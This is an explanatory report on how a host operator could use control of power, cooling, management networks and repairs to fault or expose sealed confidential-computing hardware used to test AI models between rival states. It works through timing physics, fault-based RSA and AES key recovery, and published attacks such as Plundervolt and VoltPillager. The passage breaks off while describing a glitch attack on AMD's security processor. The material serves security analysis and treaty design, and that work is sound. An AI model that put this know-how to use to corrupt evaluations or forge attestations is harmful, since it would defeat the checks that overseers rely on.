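# Fault injection by the site operator: how control of power, cooling and repairs can corrupt or expose sealed confidential computing

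## What the site operator still controls when the hardware is sealed

Confidential computing is a set of processor features that let a program work on secret data inside a machine whose owner cannot read the data or change the program. Cloud companies sell it to customers who want to rent computers without trusting the company that runs them. Researchers on AI governance have proposed it for a harder setting, in which two rivals, usually states, want an AI model tested and neither will show the other its secrets. A fault is a physical disturbance, such as a change in a processor's voltage, clock or temperature, that makes a circuit compute or store a wrong value. Fault injection is the deliberate use of faults as an attack. An outsider would have to break in to attempt it, but the site operator already supplies the electricity and cooling and employs the people who do the repairs.

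Suppose two states agree to test every large new AI model for skill at cyberattacks before its developer may release it. One state, the visiting party, has a model to test, and the other, the host, owns and runs the server room where the test takes place. The visiting party sends its model as an encrypted file. Engineers from both sides inspect the servers, close them, and put seals on the cases, the racks and the door. The servers then send the visiting party a signed statement of the software they are running, and the visiting party sends back the key that decrypts the model. The model answers test questions for a few days and is given a score.

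The case is hypothetical, but most of its components are commercially available. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar standoff between the model owner, the data owner and the operator of the machines. It proposes nearly the same remedy, in which a key server releases the key to the encrypted model only after the hardware has proved its state. The two states could also swap roles, with the visiting party bringing questions to test the host's own model. Either way, the visiting party's model, questions or verdict depends on hardware in someone else's building.

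### What an enclave, an attestation and a seal each prove

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor that hides and protects a computation from the rest of the machine. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the chip encrypts data whenever it leaves for the separate memory chips and holds the keys in registers that no software can read. An administrator with full control of the operating system therefore sees only encrypted data. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single application this way, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). NVIDIA's GPUs have had a matching mode since the Hopper generation, in which the enclave on the main processor and the GPU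 agree on keys and encrypt what passes between them. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model is unencrypted within the GPU's own memory, because the GPU could not otherwise compute with it.

These protections keep the host's software out, but they do not guarantee that the processor calculates correctly. The circuits inside an enclave need the same steady voltage as the rest of the chip. Memory checks do not catch calculation errors either. Some Intel processors attach a short check value to every line of data they write to memory, and reject the line if someone has altered it before they read it back (Intel, 2026). But if the processor computes a wrong number before writing it, that number still gets a valid check value.

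Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which code and settings an enclave is running. As the machine starts, it computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each piece of software it loads and adds the hash to a running record. The processor signs that record with a key whose certificates lead back to the manufacturer. The visiting party compares the hashes with the ones it expects and, if they match, sends its secrets. The check shows that a genuine chip started the agreed software, but somebody still has to read and test the code to establish whether it does what it should. Gloria Z adds that a record made at launch does not automatically hold afterwards, and that anyone who obtains a signing key can in principle produce valid statements without the chip. The attestation also does not record the chip's voltage or temperature after launch.

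A seal is a device on a case, rack or door that shows whether someone has opened it. If a good seal is intact at the end of the test, inspectors can conclude that nobody has reached the circuit boards since they last looked. The seal does not stop anyone from getting in, and a broken one does not show who broke it or what they did inside. It also does not show what came in through the cables and pipes, which must enter the sealed enclosure for the servers to run.

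### What crosses the sealed boundary

The test questions and answers cross the boundary encrypted, and confidential computing exists to protect them. Electricity, cooling, management traffic and repair staff also cross it.

Electricity reaches the rack from the grid or from generators, through transformers, batteries and distribution panels. The host controls all of this equipment within the site. Inside the server's case, the electricity passes through a power supply and then a voltage regulator, the circuit beside the processor that converts the board's supply to the low voltage the chip uses. The host cannot touch these components while the seals hold, and measurements are needed to show how much of a disturbance in the building's power would get past them. Researchers have caused faults in enclaves on individual processors. Gloria Z cites PlunderVolt, in which attackers used a software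 interface for tuning voltage and frequency to cause errors that leaked keys, a vulnerability that a patch could close. It is an inference from this chip-level demonstration that a host could do something similar from the building's switchroom.

The host runs the chillers, pumps and room fans, and sets the temperature of the air or liquid coolant that reaches the servers. Fans inside the case can speed up when the processor gets hot, but they can only move the air that the host supplies.

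The site operator also controls the management network. Server boards normally carry a management controller, or BMC, a small separate computer with its own network connection that lets technicians look after very large numbers of machines remotely. In a 2025 white paper on its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA says a technician can use the BMC to open a remote desktop on the main processor, update firmware, read temperatures and control the power. The company warns that the effects of this access in the wrong hands "can be catastrophic", so its GPUs close the paths that lead to a customer's data and leave only anonymous readings of the card's health. This protects the data, but the site operator can still control the power through the management network. Sealing the case doesn't prevent this, because the network cable passes through the seal by design.

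Fans, disks and power supplies fail, and somebody has to open the case to replace them. The host normally employs or hires the technicians, decides who enters the room and keeps the spare parts. NVIDIA's white paper mentions restricted entry, vetted technicians and isolated management networks as measures for physically securing a data centre. These measures are sensible, but in the example's server room, the rival restricts entry and vets the technicians.

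### Three aims a host could have

A host could use this control to make the test produce a wrong result, to extract a secret, or to stop the test. These attacks require different methods and cause different damage.

A wrong test result harms the visiting party whichever model is under test. If the model is the visiting party's own, a sound model fails and the visiting party has to hold it back. If the model is the host's, the visiting party relies on a false result about its rival. The kind of error the host wants depends on the test. On a reliability test, the host would want its own model to score high, and stray arithmetic errors are a poor way to raise a score. A model passes a test for dangerous skills by scoring low, so the host could gain if its own model made mistakes on the right questions.

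A host might try to extract the weights of the visiting party's model (the learned numbers that make it up), the test questions, or the keys inside the processor. A host whose own model is under test has no weights to steal, but it would still like to see the visiting party's questions, since a developer who knows them can train a model to pass. An attestation key may be more useful than either, because the host could use it to sign a statement that the agreed software ran when it did not. The host could then produce a false verdict without disturbing any calculations during the test.

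The site operator can easily stop the test, and the chip makers acknowledge this. In slides on attestation, AMD describes the cloud provider as trusted for availability, meaning that the customer depends on it to keep the machine running. NVIDIA likewise says its protections do not cover disconnecting a GPU's power. It also says the encryption keys are temporary and disappear when the GPU resets, so a plain power cut should end the test without exposing the model.

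Who a stoppage harms depends on how the agreement treats a missing verdict. If a developer may not release a model until it has passed, each interruption delays a visiting party whose model is being tested, which helps its rival. If the model belongs to the host and may stay in use until it fails, the host gains by never letting the test finish, and the visiting party doesn't get its verdict. If a missing verdict counts as a failure, a host that stops the test of its own model hurts itself. Everyone notices a stoppage, but a wrong answer or a leaked key may leave no trace. This is also a problem for an honest host, which may be unable to show that it did not cause a bad result.

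### What the chip makers exclude

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA each publish which attacks their enclaves are meant to resist, and each excludes some or all physical attacks. These exclusions drew attention in 2025, when academic groups defeated enclaves with small devices placed on the connection between a processor and its memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice of 28 October named after the newest of these attacks, states that the research does not change Intel's earlier position that physical attacks of these types are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same day, states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Arm had given the same answer to an earlier attack of this kind.

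Intel and AMD have since added detail without changing the limits of their threat models. Intel's technical paper, revised in April 2026, grades the protection of memory against a physical attacker. Secrecy is partial in both modes. Protection against altered data is absent in the basic mode and partial in the stronger one. Neither mode protects against replay, in which an attacker replaces new data with old. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), published in August, describes a flaw that could let an attacker with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor, which gathers the measurements for attestation. AMD again placed the attack outside its threat model, but this time it supplied fixes as an extra layer of defence. A manufacturer may therefore fix a flaw that falls outside its threat model, though a visiting party could hardly count on it.

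NVIDIA's position is less clear. Its white paper promises protection against "basic" physical attacks, but not against "sophisticated" ones or denial of service. Basic attacks include using devices to eavesdrop on the memory connection or on the link between processor and GPU. Gu and colleagues give opening the chip's package to probe its wiring as an example of a sophisticated attack. These terms don't make clear whether a brief dip in the supply voltage is covered. The promise about memory also depends on processors from Intel and AMD, and neither company makes that promise. According to SecurityWeek, the TEE.fail researchers also broke the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because it depends on trust in the enclave on the main processor.

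These notices all respond to attacks on memory or firmware, not to tampering with power or cooling. AMD's wording is broad enough to cover any physical attack. Intel's refers to "these types of physical attacks", so applying it to a disturbed power supply is an inference, though a fairly safe one. Some guidance for users is more optimistic than the manufacturers are. For example, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital custody firm's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

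### Why the exclusion weighs more between rivals

A cloud customer can accept the exclusion of physical attacks because the cloud company also fears hackers and rogue employees, guards against them with cameras and locked cages, and has contracts to honour and a reputation to lose. Between rivals, the guards may work for the attacker. Gloria Z therefore treats physical attacks as in scope for a treaty, where the inspected party has physical access to the chips, and regards stealing keys through the memory connection as "relatively low-hanging fruit" there. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail is cheap and takes three minutes, but the attacker must both reach a memory slot and control the kernel, the core of the operating system. An intruder would struggle to get both, but a host has both from the start unless seals and inspectors keep it away from the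 memory slot.

Chip makers' advice is also much less useful here. Intel recommends that those who rely on its enclaves understand how well the machines are physically protected, and notes that an owner can show during attestation which machines it controls. This helps a cloud customer confirm that the server belongs to a company it has reason to trust, but the visiting party already knows that the server belongs to its rival. A state also has the time and money to buy identical servers, practise on them in private for months, and make its one real attempt only when the method works reliably.

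Proposals for verifying AI agreements therefore do not rely on the chips alone for physical security. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. One of their schemes depends on a "mutually verified data center" that can run computations without exposing the data. They treat the location and physical control of the crucial hardware as a political choice, with a neutral data centre among the options. Other designers assume cameras, sensors or vetted guards for as long as the equipment is in use, because they doubt that tamper-evident devices alone would hold against a state. Such guarding is good at catching someone who opens a case or swaps a part. But the host still supplies electricity and coolant by agreement, and a guard at the server-room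 door cannot see the host's switchroom or pumps.

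## Theory: how low voltage, a fast clock or heat becomes a wrong answer or a leaked key

A processor works in steps, and a clock signal sets how long each step lasts. At 2 GHz, or two billion ticks a second, each step has 500 picoseconds (trillionths of a second, ps) to finish. Low voltage slows the circuits, and a faster clock leaves them less time. Heat can also slow them, though in some chips it speeds them up. If a signal arrives too late, the chip ends up with a wrong value and usually keeps computing with it.

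### The timing condition

Between ticks, a processor holds its intermediate results in small storage cells called flip-flops. When the clock ticks, each flip-flop copies the value at its input and keeps it until the next tick. The new values then travel through a chain of logic gates, the switches that carry out additions and multiplications, to the next row of flip-flops. Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo (2017), in *CLKscrew*, give the condition for a correct result:

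clock period ≥ path delay + hold time + set-up time + K

The path delay is the time a signal takes to travel the slowest route through the gates. The hold and set-up times are brief intervals in which a flip-flop needs a steady input, and K is a constant of the design. If the signal is late, the flip-flop keeps its old value and the next stage uses that value. The circuit is not damaged and works correctly again once the voltage or clock returns to normal.

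The supply voltage matters because it determines how fast the gates switch. A gate passes on a signal by charging or draining the wire that leads to the next gate. The charge is proportional to the supply voltage V. The current that moves it depends on how far V exceeds the threshold voltage Vth, the level at which a transistor starts to conduct. Dividing the charge by the current gives the delay t of a gate:

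t ∝ V / (V − Vth)^a

The law for the current comes from *Alpha-Power Law MOSFET Model and its Applications to CMOS Inverter Delay* (Sakurai and Newton, 1990). Sakurai and Newton measured the exponent a as 1.2 and 1.5 for the two types of transistor in a chip of the time, compared with 2 in older theory. *Faults That Fortify* (Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2026) applies the same delay law to graphics processors, with a between 1 and 2. The delay law becomes inaccurate when the supply voltage is close to the threshold.

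With a threshold of 0.35 V and an exponent of 1.3, the formula gives 1.0/0.65^1.3, or about 1.75, at 1.0 V. At 0.8 V it gives 0.8/0.45^1.3, or about 2.26, so the gates are about 29% slower. The table applies this to two paths in a 2 GHz chip, counting the flip-flops' own times as part of each path.

| Supply voltage | Longer path | Shorter path |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 V | 400 ps | 350 ps |
| 0.9 V | 447 ps | 391 ps |
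| 0.8 V | 516 ps (too late) | 452 ps |
| 0.7 V | 626 ps (too late) | 548 ps (too late) |

At 0.8 V, this chip still gets the right result for operations that use only the shorter path, but it may get a wrong one for any that depend on the longer path. The example is invented, but the voltages are realistic. *Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2025) reports the first errors on a real programmable chip at 0.807 V, compared with a normal supply of 1.0 V.

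Raising the clock speed reduces the same margin by shortening the step. At 1.0 V the longer path fails once the clock exceeds 2.5 GHz, because the step is then shorter than 400 ps. Two disturbances that are harmless separately can also cause a fault together. The path works at 1.0 V with a 2.3 GHz clock, which allows 435 ps, and at 0.9 V with a 2 GHz clock, but at 0.9 V and 2.3 GHz it is 12 ps late. A glitch is a brief, deliberate disturbance of voltage or clock meant to cause a fault. *SoK*, a survey of fault attacks by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), cites experiments in which voltage glitches and clock glitches produced identical faults. A host outside a sealed case can disturb the voltage more easily than the clock, because the electricity comes in through the seal while the processor generates its fast clock internally.

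### What heat does

In older chips a hot transistor carries less current, so heat also slows the gates and reduces the margin. *A Novel Thermal Network Model and Electro-Thermal Coupling Study* (2025), a simulation of recent transistor designs, found that a gate's own heat raised its delay by less than 1% under a light electrical load and by 6.7% under a heavy one. In the worked example the longer path takes 478 ps at 0.85 V, and another 6.7% would bring it to 510 ps, just past the limit. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues saw a similar effect on a real processor in *Plundervolt*, the voltage attack on Intel enclaves mentioned earlier. The processor made errors after a smaller voltage cut at 47°C than at 39°C.

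But heat also lowers the threshold voltage, which speeds up the gates. If Vth in the example falls by 0.03 V, that alone makes the gates about 6% faster at 1.0 V and 8% faster at 0.8 V. Chips that run on low voltages may therefore gain more speed from heat than they lose. *Reversed Temperature-Dependent Propagation Delay Characteristics in Nanometer CMOS Circuits* (Kumar and Kursun, 2006) reported this reversal for 45-nanometre circuits at their normal voltage. According to *A Thermally-Aware Energy Minimization Methodology for Global Interconnects*, by Shahsavani, Shafaei and colleagues, gates in chips with fin-shaped transistors get faster when hot, while the long wires across the chip get slower. A host could not tell from theory alone whether warm coolant would bring a modern processor closer to an error or further from one, and in some chips unusually cold coolant might be more dangerous.

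Memory chips fail differently because the usual type, DRAM, stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every bit at regular intervals by reading and rewriting it. Heat speeds up the leak, and a cell that loses its charge before the next refresh loses its bit, however slow the clock. Oren Lab's *Fault Attacks*, a set of university course notes, describes an experiment in which researchers filled a computer's memory with small data structures and warmed the memory chip with a 50 W lamp until a few bits flipped. One of the damaged structures gave them access to the whole memory. They did not need to target a particular bit, because almost any flip would be useful to them. The attack would be harder on a server, whose memory typically corrects one wrong bit in a group and detects two. The researchers also needed their own program running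 on the machine.

Heat can expose secrets in processors as well. In *The Temperature Side Channel and Heating Fault Attacks*, Hutter and Schmidt (2014) ran a device above its rated temperature and used the resulting errors to attack its RSA encryption. Most devices today have temperature sensors that shut them down before they get that hot, so an overheated server is more likely to stop than to leak a key.

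### The narrow band between correct operation and a crash

Undervolting means running a chip below the voltage that its clock speed requires. *Scrooge Attack* (2021), which describes a hypothetical cloud company that undervolts its customers' machines for profit, divides the voltage range into three regions. In the safe region, every result is correct. In the failure region, the operating system cannot start. In the small critical region between them, the processor runs but occasionally produces a wrong result.

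This region is narrow because designers save power by using smaller, slower gates wherever a path would otherwise finish long before the next tick. In *Designing a Processor From the Ground Up to Allow Voltage/Reliability Tradeoffs*, Kahng, Kang and colleagues found that most paths in the processor modules they studied were nearly as long as the longest. Once the longest path is late, many others soon are too. In their simulations, a module that helps fetch instructions made no errors at 1.0 V, but its error rate was about 11% at 0.9 V and 50% at 0.7 V. Not every module failed so abruptly. A division unit's error rate was still only about 1% at 0.5 V.

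Patel (2008), in *CMOS Process Variations*, proposed that large chips pass almost directly from no errors to massive failure. He imagined a chip with a million flip-flops, of which 100,000 sit at the end of a nearly critical path. If a tenth of those receive their signal late, the chip makes 10,000 errors in one clock cycle. He also lowered the voltage on four PowerPC processors in 130 tests. Every test ended in a hang or a crash, and he never saw a wrong number first. A newer Intel processor behaved the same way. Patel argued that the circuits that control the order of instructions fail along with the arithmetic, so the program breaks down before it can output a wrong answer.

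Later measurements did find a narrow band of errors. Papadimitriou, Kaliorakis and colleagues (2021), in *A System-Level Voltage/Frequency Scaling Characterization Framework for Multicore CPUs*, tested an ARM server chip with a normal voltage of 980 millivolts. The chip misbehaved without crashing over a range 0 to 40 millivolts wide, depending on the core, the program and the run. Within that range, the chip might report an error, the program might crash, or the program might finish normally with a wrong output that the hardware does not report as an error. Engineers call the last case silent data corruption, and it is the one a dishonest host would want.

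Murdock and colleagues found a band of similar width on one Intel processor, which crashed about 30 millivolts below the voltage at which it made one error in a billion multiplications. They could make multiplications fail, but not additions or simple bit operations, probably because a multiplication passes through more gates. This helps explain why the band exists, since the operating system can keep running while the multiplier gets a few products wrong.

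The chance of a fault rises steeply within the band. Omidi and colleagues, who kept a graphics processor running while it made small arithmetic errors, describe the growth as exponential. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) reports the same pattern in the fast memory that sits beside many AI processors. The memory had no faults from 1.2 V down to 0.98 V and exponentially more below that, until it stopped working and needed a restart. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026) simulated circuits for radio antennas and found that errors began at 0.55 V and soon affected nearly every trial.

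A host could not look up where the band lies, because it varies between chips of the same model. In the Plundervolt tests, one of three Intel processors with the same model number tolerated a much larger voltage cut than the other two, and the cores within the ARM chip also differed. A host could learn the method on identical servers, but would still have to find the exact voltage on the sealed machine, where lowering it too far causes a visible crash.

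### How one wrong signature reveals a key

*On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 1997) showed that a single arithmetic error can expose a secret key. Its best-known attack is on RSA, a common system for digital signatures. An RSA public key consists of an exponent e and a number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. The signer has a secret exponent d and signs a message x by computing x^d mod N, the remainder when x^d is divided by N. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e mod N, which gives back x. Anyone who finds p and q can compute d and sign any message.

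Most implementations compute the signature in two halves, one modulo p and one modulo q, and then combine them. This method makes the attack easy. It is also about four times faster, according to *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), an expanded version of the paper.

Take p = 11 and q = 13, so that N = 143, with e = 7 and d = 103. To sign the message 5, the chip computes 5^103 mod 11, which is 4, and 5^103 mod 13, which is 8. The correct signature is 125, the only number below 143 that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 and 8 when divided by 13. Verifying it gives back the message, since 125^7 mod 143 is 5.

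Now suppose a late signal changes the 8 to a 9. The chip combines 4 and 9 and outputs the signature 48, which is still correct modulo 11 but wrong modulo 13. So 48^7 − 5 is divisible by 11 but not by 13. The attacker knows all the numbers in that expression. Since 48^7 mod 143 is 126, and 126 − 5 is 121, the attacker takes the greatest common divisor of 121 and 143, which is 11. Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other prime, 13, which breaks the key. Real primes have hundreds of digits, and nobody can find them from N by any known practical method on an ordinary computer, but a greatest common divisor is quick to compute even for numbers that large.

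Arjen Lenstra worked out this version, which needs only one faulty signature and the message. The original attack compared a good signature with a bad one. In the example, the difference is 125 − 48 = 77, which also shares the factor 11 with 143. The attack works with any kind and number of errors, as long as they all fall in one half. If both halves go wrong, for instance giving 5 and 9 instead of 4 and 8, the chip outputs 126. The greatest common divisor of 126^7 − 5 and 143 is then 1, which doesn't give the attacker a factor. The attacker also must see the faulty signature, so a chip that checks each signature before releasing it defeats the attack.

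Other schemes take more faulty results to break. Boneh and colleagues estimated that breaking RSA computed in one piece would take about 1,000 faulty signatures for a key of the size then common, and that breaking the Schnorr identification scheme would take about 10,000 faulty runs. They called their attacks theoretical at the time. Murdock and colleagues later carried out the two-halves attack on an Intel enclave and recovered a 2,048-bit key from a single faulty result. They also caused errors in elliptic-curve signatures, a common alternative to RSA, but did not extract a key from them.

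### Differential fault analysis of AES

AES is the standard method for encrypting bulk data, including the contents of an enclave's memory. It uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt, and it has no secret primes for an attacker to find. The usual fault attack on AES is differential fault analysis, in which the attacker encrypts the same data twice, disturbs one run, and compares the outputs to work out the key.

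With a 128-bit key, AES encrypts a 16-byte block in ten rounds. A normal round replaces each byte using a fixed table, moves the bytes around, mixes them in groups of four, and combines them with a round key derived from the main key. The last round leaves out the mixing. Suppose a fault flips one bit just before the last table lookup, so that the correct and faulty outputs differ in one byte. The attacker guesses the matching byte of the last round key, uses it to undo the last round for both outputs, and checks whether the results differ by exactly one bit. The right guess always passes, but on average fewer than ten of the 256 guesses do, and a second faulty output usually leaves only one. Once the attacker has all 16 bytes of the round key, they can run the derivation backwards to get the main key.

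A fault two rounds earlier gives more information. One wrong byte in round 8 becomes four wrong bytes at the start of round 9 and 16 at the start of round 10, so a single faulty output depends on every byte of the last round key. Murdock and colleagues used this to recover a full AES key from an enclave in a couple of minutes, with one correct output, one faulty output and about four billion trial encryptions. If the fault comes much earlier, the later rounds scramble its effect too much for comparing the two outputs to help. The method also fails when the attacker cannot get the same data encrypted twice in the same way. GCM, a common mode of AES, mixes in a number that should never repeat, so the attack does not apply to it directly.

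### How precise each attack has to be

Leaking a key takes the most precision. The fault has to land in one half of a signature or in the right round of AES, the program must still finish, and the host must obtain the faulty output. Changing the supply voltage is imprecise because it affects the whole chip at once. Liu and colleagues quote a success rate of 1.4% for voltage and clock glitches and nearly 100% for lasers, which can hit a single bit but require the attacker to open the chip's package. Each figure comes from one published experiment, so the comparison is rough. When Murdock and colleagues first lowered the voltage for an entire RSA operation, the results were useless, presumably because both halves were wrong. They got the key only after they limited the voltage drop to part of the operation.

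Repetition can make up for some of this. The AES faults in the same study were spread evenly across the ten rounds, so about one in ten hit any particular round. An attacker who can trigger the same encryption repeatedly can keep trying until a fault hits the right round. But if the visiting party's software rarely uses its keys, the host gets few attempts.

Corrupting a result takes less precision, because the fault can land in many places. At an error rate of one in a billion, a model that performs ten billion multiplications for each word of its answer would make about ten errors per word. That rate comes from an Intel processor, so it is only a rough guide for the graphics processors that run most large models. Some of the errors could be large. *GAVINA* (2025) models undervolting in an AI chip and places most errors in the high-value bits of a sum, because carrying digits that far takes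 longest. But the host must keep the voltage inside the narrow band throughout the attack, and many errors will not change the model's answer. Producing a particular false verdict is harder still, because the errors have to affect the right questions in the right direction.

Stopping a run takes no precision at all. Any voltage below the band will do it, at any moment.

This ranking gives some idea of what a host could do from outside the case. A disturbance in the building's power reaches every component in the server and is slow compared with a processor: one cycle of 50 Hz mains lasts as long as 40 million ticks of a 2 GHz clock. Such a disturbance looks well suited to stopping a test and might corrupt one, but it is a poor way to corrupt only one half of a signature calculation. This is an inference from the timing, because the Plundervolt attacks used the processor's own voltage controls,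 not the building's power.

### Why encryption and attestation miss the error

The Plundervolt faults happened inside the processor, so the check on memory did not catch them. In the RSA example, the enclave would store 48 instead of 125 and later read back 48, so the check would pass. The check does catch faults in the memory itself. When an attacker flips bits in an enclave's memory under Intel's older SGX design, the check detects the change and the whole machine halts.

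A wrong multiplication doesn't change the software that an attestation identifies. The visiting party could therefore request a new attestation before and after every test question and get a valid one each time, provided the voltage was normal while the chip was signing. A fault during the attestation itself is easier to notice. Murdock and colleagues disturbed the instructions that SGX enclaves use to derive keys and attest to their code, and concluded that an attestation faulted in this way would fail. They warned that the wrongly derived keys might still reveal something about the chip's permanent secret, but did not investigate further.

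Self-tests have the same weakness, because a chip can pass one at normal voltage and make an error a moment later. Boneh and colleagues wrote that their results suggest the self-tests in a US government standard for cryptographic equipment are not enough, and that a device needs to fully verify the values it computes. Even when someone catches a wrong value, they may not be able to tell what caused it, because a late signal can leave the same wrong bit whether it comes from a weak chip or from the host's interference. Singh, an engineer at Auburn University, has studied the suspicion that many intermittent errors in ordinary computers come from paths with too little timing margin that factory tests missed.

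## Laboratory attacks on enclave processors, sorted by the access each one needed

Researchers long assumed that causing a fault in a chip required physical access to it. *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2020) dates the change to 2014, when another group found that a program could flip bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. Between 2017 and 2023, several groups published experiments that used voltage or clock faults to break enclaves on phones, PCs and servers. In some, the attacker only ran software on the machine. In others, the attacker attached a device to the circuit board, and in one, access to the server's management controller was enough. A seal on the case affects only some of these kinds of access.

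### Software running on the machine

CLKSCREW was the first attack to use a processor's own power-saving controls against an enclave. Tang and colleagues carried it out on a Nexus 6, a phone with an ARM processor whose enclave, TrustZone, keeps sensitive code apart from the rest of the phone. To save battery, the phone's operating system lowers the processor's voltage and clock speed when there is little to do. Tang and colleagues wrote a malicious driver, software with full rights over the operating system, and used it to run the clock too fast for the voltage. The phone's four cores share one voltage supply but have separate clocks, so the attackers could disturb the core running the protected code without disturbing their own.

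The attackers extracted a secret AES key from a decryption program inside TrustZone. In a second attack, they made TrustZone load a program that they had signed themselves, which its signature check should have rejected. This attack leaked no key. Instead, the fault changed the result of the signature check, so the attackers' code ran inside the protected area.

The makers of the phone and its chip reproduced the fault within three weeks of hearing about it and began work on fixes. Tang and colleagues blamed the design of energy management rather than a hardware or software bug. That design gave software free control of the voltage and clock for efficiency. A sealed case would not have stopped the attack, which needed only the driver.

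Plundervolt applied the same idea to Intel's SGX enclaves, using voltage instead of the clock. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented control that let the operating system raise or lower the voltage. Murdock and colleagues lowered the voltage just before the processor entered an enclave and restored it afterwards. The voltage took a fraction of a millisecond to fall, and the delay varied between attempts, but the attacking program could read the current voltage and wait until it was low enough.

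All nine SGX processors in the study were vulnerable, but they were all desktop and laptop chips. The researchers also tested one Xeon, from Intel's line for servers and workstations, and the control did not change its voltage. That chip lacked SGX, so the result is weak evidence about servers that have it.

Besides exposing RSA and AES keys, Plundervolt could also harm programs that do no cryptography. Programs often use multiplication to work out where in memory to store something. If the product is wrong, an enclave with no bugs in its code can write its data into ordinary memory, where the host's software can read it. Murdock and colleagues demonstrated this redirection and also caused overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space it has reserved. An enclave that holds a model would therefore be at risk even if it rarely used a key.

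Murdock and colleagues reported the attack to Intel in June 2019. Two other teams had found the same weakness, and Intel treated all three reports as one vulnerability. Chen and colleagues later examined Intel's two-part fix. An update to the BIOS, the software that starts the machine, switched off the voltage control. An update to the processor's internal code then added the state of that control to the attestation. If the control is still on, Intel's attestation service reports that the machine needs reconfiguring.

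On two of the three machines that Chen and colleagues tested, the newest BIOS still allowed undervolting, so installing every available update was not enough. A remote party could find this out only from the attestation. A visiting party would therefore have to reject any machine whose attestation carries the warning, even if the host says the machine is up to date.

A sealed case would not have stopped Plundervolt, because the attacker needs administrator rights on the machine and can use them over a network. In the server-room example, the host would normally have those rights. The two sides could agree on and inspect all the software outside the enclave, but enclaves are meant to make that unnecessary.

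These attacks also have practical limits. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024), a survey of them, notes that many chips give the operating system no direct access to the voltage or clock. Voltage regulators respond more slowly than clock circuits, and devices differ so much that a method that works on one may be impossible on another. There is little public evidence for server chips. AMD (2022) fixed a flaw that could have caused a "system voltage malfunction" in the unit that manages power inside its server processors. AMD expected this to interrupt service, and did not list wrong results or leaked secrets among the effects.

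Even after Intel's fix, host software could corrupt an enclave by means other than voltage. *StackWarp*, presented at USENIX Security in 2026, describes an attack on AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5, the last of which is in AMD's current servers. These processors can run two programs on one core (hyperthreading), and an undocumented switch in the core affects both. An attacker can flip the switch from one program to shift the other's stack pointer, which records where in memory that program keeps its temporary values and the place to return to after each subroutine. The protected program then continues with the wrong data or jumps to the wrong code.

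StackWarp changes no voltage, clock or temperature, but it can do much the same damage as Plundervolt. According to The Hacker News (2026), it recovers a 2,048-bit RSA key from a single faulty signature. It can also bypass a password check and take over the whole protected virtual machine. AMD released fixes for its main processors in July and October 2025. CISPA, the German security research centre behind the work, says the attack requires hyperthreading to be on. Before sending any secrets, a visiting party should therefore insist on the updates and, if it wants to be careful, on having hyperthreading turned off, neither of which depends on seals on the case.

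### Contact with the circuit board

VoltPillager showed that Intel's fix for Plundervolt left the connection between the processor and its voltage regulator unprotected. The fix stopped software from changing the voltage through the processor. But the processor sets its voltage by sending commands to a separate regulator, which accepts any correctly formatted command without verifying that the processor sent it.

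Chen and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Plundervolt, built a device for about $30 that sends its own messages over this link. It worked on fully updated machines with the software control switched off. They repeated the Plundervolt attacks and recovered secret keys from a widely used cryptography library and from Microsoft's unmodified sample enclave program. They also found a new kind of fault, in which the processor writes a value to memory slightly late. A program that reads the memory in the meantime gets the old value, so this fault affects far more operations than the faulty multiplications in Plundervolt.

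VoltPillager made physical attacks on SGX affordable for almost anyone who could open the case. An earlier physical attack, which eavesdropped on the connection to the memory, needed a signal analyser that cost about $170,000. But the VoltPillager researchers ruined one of their boards with an accidental short circuit, and the processor froze if the device's messages collided with its own too often. A host would presumably make such mistakes on a practice machine.

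Chen and colleagues reported their results to Intel in March 2020. Intel replied in May that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would take no further action. The researchers pointed out that many academic designs, and some cloud companies' product descriptions, had assumed that SGX would protect against an operator with physical access to the hardware.

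Intel's answer is tolerable for a sealed server because the host would have to open the case to attach a device. A seal that is still intact at the end of a test is good evidence that nobody did so during the test, but it doesn't show whether a device was already inside. The engineers from both sides would have to find any added device before they closed the case, and a board that the host has owned for months is a good place to hide one. The difficulty of finding it is an inference from the device's size and price, as nobody has published a test of whether inspectors would spot it.

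The attack on AMD's security co-processor is a harder problem because its results last. This co-processor, a small separate processor inside each AMD server processor, manages the memory-encryption keys and signs the attestations. When the machine starts, it runs a short program that AMD built permanently into the chip. The program checks AMD's signature on the rest of the co-processor's software before loading it. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021) lowered the voltage very briefly during this check. If the drop came at the right moment, the check went wrong and the co-processor loaded the researchers' own software.

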